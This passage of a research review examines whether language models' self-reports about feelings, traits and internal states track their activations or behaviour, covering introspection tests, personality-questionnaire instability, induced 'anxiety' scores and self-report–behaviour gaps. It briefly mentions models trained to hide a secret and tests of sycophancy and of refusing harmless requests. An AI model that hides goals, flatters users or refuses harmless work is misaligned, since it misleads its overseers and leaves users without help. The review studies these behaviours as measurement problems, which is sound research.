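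The baseline also depends on how well the reader understands the text. Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge writers' ages, their native languages and the historical periods of books. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. Qwen's activations contained information that it could not report when asked directly,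 but a better reader could get much of that information from the text.

Reading a model's activations has so far added little to explanations of its ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a strong model predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters. The predicting model did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. This held for both target models and for predicting models from three companies. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide something.

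Torrielli and colleagues provide the clearest case in which the text can't explain a description. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four base models, each to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of the words. At positions where the text was identical, descriptions of a copy's activations named its own secret word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent. The describer had no extra training on the copies, so the difference must have come from their activations.

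This design compares models with different weights, so its results are evidence of a disposition from training. To detect a temporary state, researchers would have to hold both the weights and the text fixed. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports some success at this, with oracles detecting subtle steering of a model's activations before it visibly affected the text.

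## Repeating the test with other models

Skipper and colleagues also responded to the charge of circularity by pointing out that they had used more than one model. How much this helps depends on which model they changed. A questionnaire probe has a writer, which generates the response; a scorer, which embeds or rates it; and a subject, the model whose internal state is being studied. In most probes the writer is also the subject. In the altered-states experiment, however, GPT-2 was the writer, and the altered encoder was both scorer and subject. Skipper and colleagues switched the encoder from CLIP to FLAVA but kept the same writer.

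Changing only the scorer checks the measurement. If two embedding models both place the sentence about the silent house near the restlessness item, that is evidence that the sentence is about restlessness. They would give the same scores no matter who wrote it, so their agreement is not evidence about the writer.

### Why different writers agree

Repeating the test with other models is a harder test, but if the probe is circular, their answers should still agree. Ten models given the restlessness item will probably all write about restlessness because they all received the same item, just as ten programs that only copied the item would agree perfectly.

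Prompt inversion gives some idea of how much models differ in the way their responses reflect a prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained an inverter on responses from the chat version of Llama 2, then applied it to other models' responses without further training.

| Writer of the responses | Average cosine similarity to the true prompt (out of 100) | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 96.7 | 21.1% |
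| Mistral 7B | 93.4 | 7.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.0 | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 92.4 | 6.1% |

One test prompt asked which study method is the most effective when studying for a test. The inverter produced "What is the most effective study method?" from GPT-3.5's responses and "Which study method is the most effective for everybody?" from Mistral's. The cosine scores make the recovery look better than it is, since the same inverter averaged 83 to 84 on unfamiliar collections of prompts while recovering almost none exactly. But a score of 92 is well above that, and the inverter could hardly have done so well if each model's responses had reflected the prompt in a different way.

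Suhail and colleagues found the same pattern with their inverter, which they had trained on Qwen3-0.6B. With responses from other models, it recovered the exact wording of prompts much less often but could still recover their subject. On Llama 2's responses, its reported rate of exact recovery fell from 65 to 17 per cent, while the cosine similarity fell only from 86 to 84. Exact recovery also dropped sharply on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but a measure of similarity in meaning was 82, compared with 81 for Qwen's own responses.

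Models may also agree because developers train them on much the same text. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist, then answer one another's questions. One question was about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction". In 54 per cent of cases, the answering model picked the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The figure rose to 86 per cent when the writer had first written a paragraph about the invented concept, even though the answering model never saw that paragraph.

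The wording gave away some of the answers. After such a paragraph, for instance, the correct option was often the longest, and the researchers guessed 55 per cent of these questions correctly. The models still did far better, although the correct answers were not based on any fact. Models could therefore also agree about how restless they are even if none of them is restless.

Zhou and colleagues believe that overlapping training data is the biggest cause of agreement between models. GPT-2 and other older models scored at or barely above chance, so shared training is a weaker explanation for any agreement between GPT-2 and a modern model, although GPT-2 may simply be bad at multiple-choice questions. Both models would also have received the same item, which could itself explain their agreement.

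Free text also looks similar across models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave many models 100 open-ended requests and found average cosine similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' responses. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when advertising phone cases.

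Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of these models and attributed much of the similarity to "the shared geometry of answering the same prompt". Responses to different prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.11, whether or not the same model had written both. Responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Sharing a prompt did not explain all of the convergence, since the original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

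A similarity of 0.7 between two models' responses to a questionnaire item is therefore weak evidence even that the models gave the same answer. One model might have written that it walks for hours when nothing is happening, and the other that it never feels restless.

### What replication can rule out

A defender of the altered-states experiment can fairly reply that FLAVA gave a result similar to CLIP's for unity, which makes a quirk of CLIP's architecture less likely. An example of such a quirk is that the inverter Morris and colleagues built to read next-token probabilities transfers poorly to other models, because their vocabularies differ in size and this changes the shape of its input.

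Repeating the test with other models matters most when the claim is about models in general. For a claim about one model's internal state, replication is unnecessary and not much help. If only one model were restless, a true finding about it would fail to replicate, while an effect of the item's wording would replicate in every model that can read the item.

### Comparing a self-report with an outsider's guess

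Researchers can learn more by comparing a model's report about itself with another model's guess based on the same prompt and response. If the report draws on the model's own internal state, it should be more accurate than the guess. If the guess is just as accurate, the report conveyed nothing that was not already in the text. Philosophers call the advantage people have over observers in knowing their own mental states privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour.

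The comparison needs a fact the experimenter can check, and temperature is a convenient one. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* describes attempts to get Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to report its own temperature. When asked only for an estimate, the model usually denied having a temperature. The researchers then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW, on the grounds that the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5 it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered HIGH.

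The paper counts these answers as a minimal form of introspection, since the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer. It presents them as illustrations of a concept, not a test of accuracy, and notes that the model was sometimes wrong. It also concedes that any model could receive another model's conversation and continue it as if it had taken part.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects to this definition with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. The paper therefore proposes that a model introspects only if its process is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

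Its first experiment varied the prompt as well as the temperature. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, and the subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Each model completed 567 trials, with three runs of each combination at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2.

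All four models nearly always answered HIGH after writing a "crazy" sentence and LOW after a "factual" one, whatever the real temperature. The sentence's subject had less effect, but three of them answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

The second experiment used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. It compared the accuracy of three kinds of judgement:

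- **Self-reflection:** the writer judged its own temperature straight after writing the sentence, as in the first experiment.
- **Within-model prediction:** the same model received the sentence in a new prompt, which described it as the work of an unnamed language model and stated what kind of sentence the writer had been asked for.
- **Across-model prediction:** a different model received that same prompt.

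Accuracy in the experiment was no better than chance. Self-reflection had no advantage, so there was no evidence that something from the act of writing helped the model. Nor was within-model prediction better than across-model prediction, which would have suggested that it helps to be the same model as the writer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes the result as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, but with accuracy at chance, no model could.

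The wording of the prompts explains much of this failure. Half of the temperatures were high and half were low, so a model that always answers HIGH after "crazy" and LOW after "factual" is right half the time on those sentences. Even if it judged every neutral sentence correctly, its overall accuracy would be only 67 per cent.

Temperature is also an unpromising test of self-access because it acts only on the finished token scores. Information about it can reach the model only through the tokens drawn, which an outsider can also read. The model that wrote the text might still have an advantage if it could tell that it had drawn tokens it considered unlikely, but these models showed no sign of this. The experiments are good evidence against treating temperature reports as self-access, but much weaker evidence about reports of something the activations do represent, as they might represent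 an emotion.

### Choosing a fair outsider

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists results both for and against privileged access. The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses, such as what a response's second character would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8 per cent. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

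Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's doubts about its answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. The trained models also failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the name of a story's main character.

Llama may also have beaten GPT-4o simply because Llama resembles itself more than GPT-4o does. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this possibility on 21 open models that had no special training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, or whether a single sentence was acceptable, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers did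 not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched the probabilities of a sister model trained from a different random start. Comparing a model with one as different as GPT-4o can therefore make the model's access to its own states look stronger than it is.

Lindsey accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. On this view, the results do not require a model to be explicitly aware of its own processing. The advantage also does not always appear. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour, neither model predicted itself better than the other model did after training on the same data.

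Conversely, the test can miss a model's private information about itself if the outside model behaves too similarly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on its own. But any two models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones, so a signal about one model's success also predicted the other's. On the questions where the models differed, probes on a model's own activations did about 5 per cent better for facts and no better for mathematics. This shows that the activations contain some private information about factual recall, but not that the model can report it.

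The outsider can be a simple classifier instead of a language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a task in which Llama predicted labels that researchers had derived from its own activations. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of the input words matched or beat Llama. In a version where the labels no longer followed the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

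For a questionnaire probe, the best comparison model would be one closely related to the subject, such as a copy with slightly different training, and the items should be ones on which the two are known to differ. Researchers would also need a correct answer to compare with each report. They set the temperature and can observe the second character of a response, but they have no such answer for an item about restlessness.

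## Rewording the questionnaire and comparing answers with behaviour

Researchers can't look up the right answer to an item about restlessness, but even without access to a model's internals, they can test its answers in two ways. They can change the wording of the questionnaire, or the text around it, and see whether the answers change. They can also give the model a task and see whether its behaviour matches its answers.

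### Reordering and rewording the items

A rating that reflects a lasting disposition should stay stable under changes that preserve the item's meaning. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* with a framework called PERSIST. They report collecting over 2 million responses from 25 models. Their methods section lists 29, some of which were used in only one experiment. The models answered the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and a 27-item questionnaire on darker traits such as narcissism. Both use a five-point scale.

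In the main experiment, each model answered the items one at a time within a single conversation, and the researchers repeated this with 250 random item orders. The temperature was 0, so random sampling had almost no effect on the answers. Even for models with more than 400 billion weights, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 points. Larger models' answers generally varied less, but they were also more extreme, and a model that nearly always answers "5" has little room to vary.

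The order of the items can affect an answer only through the earlier questions and the model's own earlier answers, so the variation must have come from these. To test the effect of this history, Tosato and colleagues also gave the models up to 100 paraphrases of each item, with and without the preceding conversation. Keeping the conversation made answers more variable in the 19 smaller models and less variable in the four largest. The large models may have used their earlier answers to stay consistent, in which case some of their consistency came from the prompt.

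The researchers rewrote items that make little sense for a chatbot, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but the answers were about as unstable as before. Letting models reason before answering usually made their ratings more variable.

A standard deviation of 0.3 matters more to a researcher who draws conclusions from a single answer, such as a "4" on a restlessness item, than to one who uses averages. A trait score in the Big Five Inventory averages about nine items. If the errors on those items were independent, a deviation of 0.3 on each would shrink to 0.1 on the average. They are probably not independent, because one conversation influences them all, but the average should still be steadier than a single answer.

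Answers also depend on how the options are presented. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put World Values Survey questions to nine models in over 167,000 simulated interviews, altering the questions and answer options in ten ways. All nine models favoured whichever option came last. Larger models were generally more robust, but paraphrases and combinations of changes still affected every model. If "strongly agree" is the last option on the restlessness item, a preference for last options will look like restlessness. A simple remedy is to ask the item again with the scale reversed and average the two results.

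Rewording experiments can show that an answer depends on wording. They are less informative when the answer stays the same, because every paraphrase keeps the item's subject. A model that had learned to deny all negative feelings would give the same answer to every rewording of a question about them.

### Anxiety scores after a distressing story

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) kept the questionnaire the same and changed the text before it. They first checked whether 12 models gave consistent answers to a 21-item anxiety questionnaire. One item was "I feel agonized over my problems", with four possible answers from "almost never" to "almost always". They tried all 24 orders of the answers and a rephrased version of each item. Only six models passed, although the standard was not strict. A correlation above 0.5 between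 answers to the original and rephrased items was enough, and at 0.5 one set of answers explains only a quarter of the variance in the other.

For the six remaining models, Coda-Forno and colleagues placed a text of about 100 words before each item. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these texts when asked to describe something that made them anxious or, for a neutral comparison, a fact they knew. All six scored higher on anxiety after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. Four also scored higher after the anxious texts than with no text. The other two, GPT-3 and Falcon, already had high scores without one.

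Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 longer and more upsetting texts in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. Their questionnaire has 20 items about how the respondent feels at the moment, such as "I am tense", and total scores range from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 without a story and 67.8 after first-person accounts of traumatic events, each about 300 words long. Scores after these accounts ranged from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military story. When a relaxation exercise followed the trauma story, the average fell to 44.4.

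One objection to reading these scores as evidence of a state in the model is that the story supplies the answer. The prompt contains a frightened person's account of an attack, followed by "I am tense" and a request for a rating. Anyone filling in the form on the narrator's behalf would choose "Very much so". A relaxation exercise adds text about calm, which makes a lower rating more suitable. We would expect both changes from a model that was good at continuing text, whatever its internal state.

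Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor and say that language models can't experience emotions in a human way. Their control texts, which were neutral, raised the score less than the trauma stories did, so it is unlikely that any 300 words would have had the same effect. But this control can't show whether the model was answering as the frightened narrator of the stories, since the neutral texts have no such narrator. A better control would have the model fill in the questionnaire three times after the same story: for itself, for the narrator and for an unconnected stranger. If its ratings for itself matched those for the narrator, reading comprehension could explain both.

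Coda-Forno and colleagues also measured bias, which the anxious texts did not mention. For example, they asked the models whether a grandfather or a grandson had been uncomfortable using a phone to book a cab. The prompt never gave enough information to tell, so choosing either person counted as biased. Compared with no text, the anxious texts multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9, and the neutral texts by about 2.0. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from having any text before the question.

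These figures hold the anxiety score constant, so they leave out part of the anxious texts' effect. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores also led to somewhat more biased answers. This is better evidence than the questionnaire scores alone, because the story doesn't supply the answer about the grandfather. But the story is still in the prompt when the model answers, and its words could affect both measures without the model representing any anxiety of its own. The pattern was also missing in GPT-4 and Claude 1, possibly because they had seen the bias test in training. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 had seen it.

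### Ratings of feelings and actual choices

Sometimes the only thing a researcher needs to change is how many items share a prompt. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They described the size of the rating for an amount *x* with a power law,

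rating = *β* *x*^*ρ*,

where *β* sets the overall strength of feeling and *ρ* sets the shape of the curve. At a *ρ* of 1, twice the money gets twice the rating. Lower values mean that the rating rises more and more slowly.

Two of the models had exponents of roughly 0.16 to 0.20 when each amount was in its own prompt, and between 0.87 and 0.98 when all the amounts appeared together in one prompt. The largest amount is 60 times the smallest, so an exponent of 0.2 makes its rating about 2.3 times as strong, while an exponent of 0.98 makes it 55 times as strong. Even if the models had feelings about money, it would be hard to say which curve described them.

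Marks and Vollberg then had the models choose between gambles and sure amounts. Eight of nine models had given gains stronger ratings than equal losses when rating them separately, but this preference for gains largely disappeared in their choices. A model's own ratings also did not reliably explain its choices better than the sums of money did. One model was a partial exception when it could see its earlier trials, but even then a standard model of choice, fitted separately to each simulated participant, explained the choices at least as well as the ratings did.

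### Questionnaire answers and realistic replies

People mostly use chatbots to get replies to questions, so a personality questionnaire should be informative about those replies. Song, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, revised in 2026). They gave eight open models two personality questionnaires and two questionnaires about values such as benevolence, power and hedonism. They presented each rating scale in both directions and averaged the results.

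For the comparison, they used a dataset of 104 real requests, from people talking to chatbots or seeking personal advice, with five possible replies to each. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires themselves. A reply counted as expressing a value or trait if the people who scored higher on it tended to identify more with the reply, with a correlation of at least 0.30. The models did not write these replies. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each model found them. Their score for a value or trait *c* was

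score(*c*) = average over requests *s* of [average over replies *r* that express *c* of log P(*r* | *s*)].

Measuring the probability a model gives to different replies avoids having to interpret free text. A model with a strong tendency towards benevolence should give benevolent replies a relatively high probability, whether or not anyone asks it about benevolence.

Each method ranks the ten values, or the five personality traits, from strongest to weakest in a given model. A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. The average correlations over the eight models were as follows.

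| Rankings compared | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Longer questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Shorter questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agree with each other much better than they agree with the replies, so a researcher who used one questionnaire to validate another would be too confident in both. But individual models varied widely. On the shorter personality questionnaire, the correlation with reply probabilities was 0.90 for Qwen2.5 72B and −0.80 for Gemma 3 27B. Rankings of only five traits are also rather coarse, since swapping two neighbouring traits lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

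Song and colleagues used the human data to check whether the questionnaires and the replies simply measure different things. They used four-fifths of the people to work out which replies went with which values and traits, then tested the result on the remaining fifth, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group. People identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, which gives us a reason to expect some link between questionnaires and replies in models too.

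Reply probabilities tend to be lower for longer replies. A 40-token reply with an average log-probability of −2 per token totals −80, while a 100-token reply with an average of −1.5 totals −150. The shorter reply scores higher even though its tokens are less likely on average. When Song and colleagues divided by length, the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained significant. But the formula also compares values that occur in different requests, without adjusting for how predictable the replies to each request are. The resulting noise may explain some of the disagreement, and the true link between questionnaires and replies could be stronger than the range of 0.11 to 0.31 suggests.

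### Items that reveal what they measure

Researchers often treat consistent answers as a sign of a real trait. If a model agrees that it is forgiving, considerate and helpful, it seems to be agreeable. Song and colleagues measured this consistency as the share of variance in item scores explained by the value or trait each item belongs to. The share was 0.53 for the longer values questionnaire, compared with 0.23 for random grouping, and 0.49 for the longer personality questionnaire, compared with 0.09. For the reply probabilities, grouping by value or trait explained no more of the variance than random grouping did.

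One explanation is that the models recognise what the items measure. The item "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" strongly hints at agreeableness. A reply about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend may express agreeableness without such a hint. The researchers showed models an item along with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of true matches a model finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the realistic replies.

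They then rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to disguise their purpose. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, consistency fell in all eight models, from an average of 0.49 to 0.24. On the values questionnaire it fell in only five, from 0.53 to 0.43, and this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Agreement with the reply probabilities rose a little on both questionnaires.

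The rewording fell well short of hiding what the items measure. The models' F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for personality but only from 0.70 to 0.63 for values, which may be why the values result is weaker. The new items also describe more specific behaviour than the old ones. Someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation, so people might answer the rewritten items less consistently too. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the drop in consistency this explains.

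Training seems to strengthen the response to recognisable items. In four pairs of models, Song and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. The trained versions were more consistent on the original values items (0.61 against 0.42), but both versions scored 0.45 on the disguised items. The p-value for this contrast was 0.0625, the lowest possible in a one-sided sign test with four pairs.

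Recognition also helps explain why role-play looks convincing on questionnaires. The researchers told models to answer as, for example, an elderly or left-wing person, and compared the change in their values with the differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.60 when values were measured with the longer values questionnaire, but −0.03 when they were measured from reply probabilities. The models could give the questionnaire answers expected of such a person, but their preferences among realistic replies did not change to match.

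This resembles the problem of demand characteristics in experiments on people, and it is also a form of circularity. If an item's wording reveals which trait it measures, and the model was trained to describe itself on that trait as a good assistant should, its answer need not depend on how it behaves elsewhere.

### One conversation or two

Suppose a model answers "4" to the restlessness item and then gives up early in a game that rewards waiting. A tendency in the weights may be the common cause of the answer and the behaviour. Alternatively, the answer may have caused the behaviour through priming by context. The "4" is part of the prompt when the game begins, and a text in which someone claims to be restless will probably continue with that person acting restlessly.

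Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, separated these explanations by running the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in two. They used 11 models and four tasks:

- a card game that measures risk-taking
- a test of sycophancy, in which the model answers a moral dilemma and then sees someone else's conflicting opinion
- a test of honesty, which compares the model's confidence with its accuracy and asks for its confidence again on review
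- a word-sorting test of implicit bias, meaning automatic associations between social groups and good or bad qualities.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, found little connection between questionnaires and such tasks. Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. But broad personality traits predict specific acts only weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. For the new study, Kocielnik and colleagues therefore added a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which uses people's intentions to predict what they will do. Its items concern the particular task, for instance whether the model intends to turn over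 cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

The researchers ran each model 54 times per task, varying the temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. They correlated answers with behaviour across each model's runs, then pooled the results.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, one conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and the other |
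|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the pooled correlation was 0.40 for the first three tasks, which is in the range found in people. It was 0.25 with the implicit-bias task included. Kocielnik and colleagues leave that task out of the main figure because implicit bias is not under deliberate control, so the theory doesn't apply to it. This is reasonable, but it makes the result look stronger. The Big Five questionnaire predicted almost nothing, even within one conversation.

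Separating the conversations removed the link for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two settings (0.59), so their behaviour must have changed. We would expect this from priming, where the models act on the questionnaire when it is in the same conversation. Much of the link for honesty remained, which fits a common cause better. We can't conclude much from the card game because both correlations were too small.

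When the researchers pooled all the tasks for each model, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Using separate conversations does not rule out every effect of wording either. The two conversations shared a system prompt, which varied between runs. If one version encouraged caution, it could have made both the answers and the behaviour more cautious, in which case the prompt would be their common cause.

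The strong negative link for implicit bias may also come from how Kocielnik and colleagues scored behaviour. Half of the runs used a questionnaire about one policy, such as sorting words without bias, and half used its opposite, sorting them quickly and by intuition. The researchers adjusted the sign of the behaviour score to match the policy. A model could always rate the unbiased policy 5 and the intuitive one 2, and always have a bias score of 0.4. After the adjustment, its runs would fall on two points, (5, −0.4) and (2, 0.4), giving a correlation of −1 although neither its ratings nor its bias ever changed. The model would still be describing itself wrongly, but we could not conclude that it becomes more biased when it expresses a stronger intention to be fair. The researchers report that they also find the implicit-bias result when they analyse the contrast between the two policies,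 which may resolve this problem. They could not run that check cleanly for honesty, so they call the honesty result provisional.

They also tried to strengthen the link between answers and behaviour by giving each model a character to play. In most cases this made the answers more stable from one conversation to the next, but it did not restore the link in any model that had lost it. Han and colleagues had similarly found that telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

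### A questionnaire written for language models

The problem could still lie in the items, since psychologists wrote them for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about language model behaviours, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

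Contreras found five factors in a statistical analysis of the answers, named them responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and kept the 100 items that measured them best. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, since the items within each factor agreed closely and the same factors appeared in both halves of the data.

To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the five factors, and three AI judges rated all of them. The main test for each factor was whether the models with the highest questionnaire scores also got the highest ratings from people.

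| Factor | Questionnaire and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings can't explain a correlation this low, because Contreras estimated from the agreement among the human raters that a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. The questionnaire failed most clearly on guardedness. People agreed most about which models were cautious, and the AI judges largely agreed with them, but the models' descriptions of their own caution did not predict these ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people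 rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71 per cent of the maximum possible given the noise in the ratings. But with only 25 models, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the true correlation could be zero. Self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12), and correlated more with how often the model offered further help (0.35). If the self-reports do reflect verbosity, they may reflect how often a model adds things nobody asked for more than how long its replies are.

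On responsiveness, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire against AI judges alone would have thought it fairly accurate. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. We would expect the questionnaire to agree more closely with AI judges if language models had learned a similar picture of a helpful assistant, and that picture shaped both their descriptions of themselves and their ratings of other models.

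The study is limited because its twenty requests cover a small part of what models do, and models from the same developer are not independent cases. The results also depended heavily on the form of the question. Besides direct statements, the questionnaire included short scenarios with four possible actions. The two kinds of item were supposed to measure the same things, but they ranked the models in unrelated ways (average correlation −0.07).

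### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies correlate different things. Kocielnik and colleagues compare different runs of one model, Song and colleagues compare different traits within one model, and Contreras compares different models. One of these correlations can be high while the others are near zero. For example, a questionnaire might correctly identify the wordiest of 25 models even if no model's rating rose and fell with its wordiness from run to run.

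The two studies do conflict on whether models that differ in self-report also differ in behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues write that they do, and that questionnaires could therefore help people choose a model. Contreras found almost no such relation. His evidence is stronger for the general habits his items describe, because he tested more than twice as many models and checked their behaviour with human raters. Kocielnik and colleagues asked about the specific task the model was about to do, so a questionnaire tied closely to one task might still help people choose a model for that task.

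Two studies also appear to disagree about stability, mostly because their methods differ. Contreras found that the models' scores hardly changed between repeated runs, whereas Tosato and colleagues found persistent instability. Contreras gave every item in a fresh conversation with fixed wording, then averaged 30 answers, so neither item order nor paraphrasing could affect the result. Both findings can be true of the same model, because its answers may be very repeatable for one exact prompt but change noticeably when the prompt does.

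### Lasting tendencies and passing states

If a model's answers in one conversation predict its behaviour in another, and the two share no wording that could explain the link, the only plausible source of the link is the model's weights. Comparing separate conversations can therefore provide good evidence of a disposition, but so far it has done so for few models and few kinds of behaviour. Measuring the behaviour itself is usually better, because researchers have to measure it anyway to find out whether the questionnaire works.

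The same design can't detect a momentary state, such as boredom after a long, tedious conversation, because moving the task to a new conversation removes the state along with the text. If the task stays in the same conversation, the text alone could still explain both the answer and the behaviour.

Martorell and Bianchi read models' activations before and after asking for a rating, and found that the question itself can also disturb what it is supposed to measure. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the state is unchanged. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a Llama model steered into a pain state answered 93.6 per cent of the time that nothing had changed.

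## Measuring the internal state before and after the question

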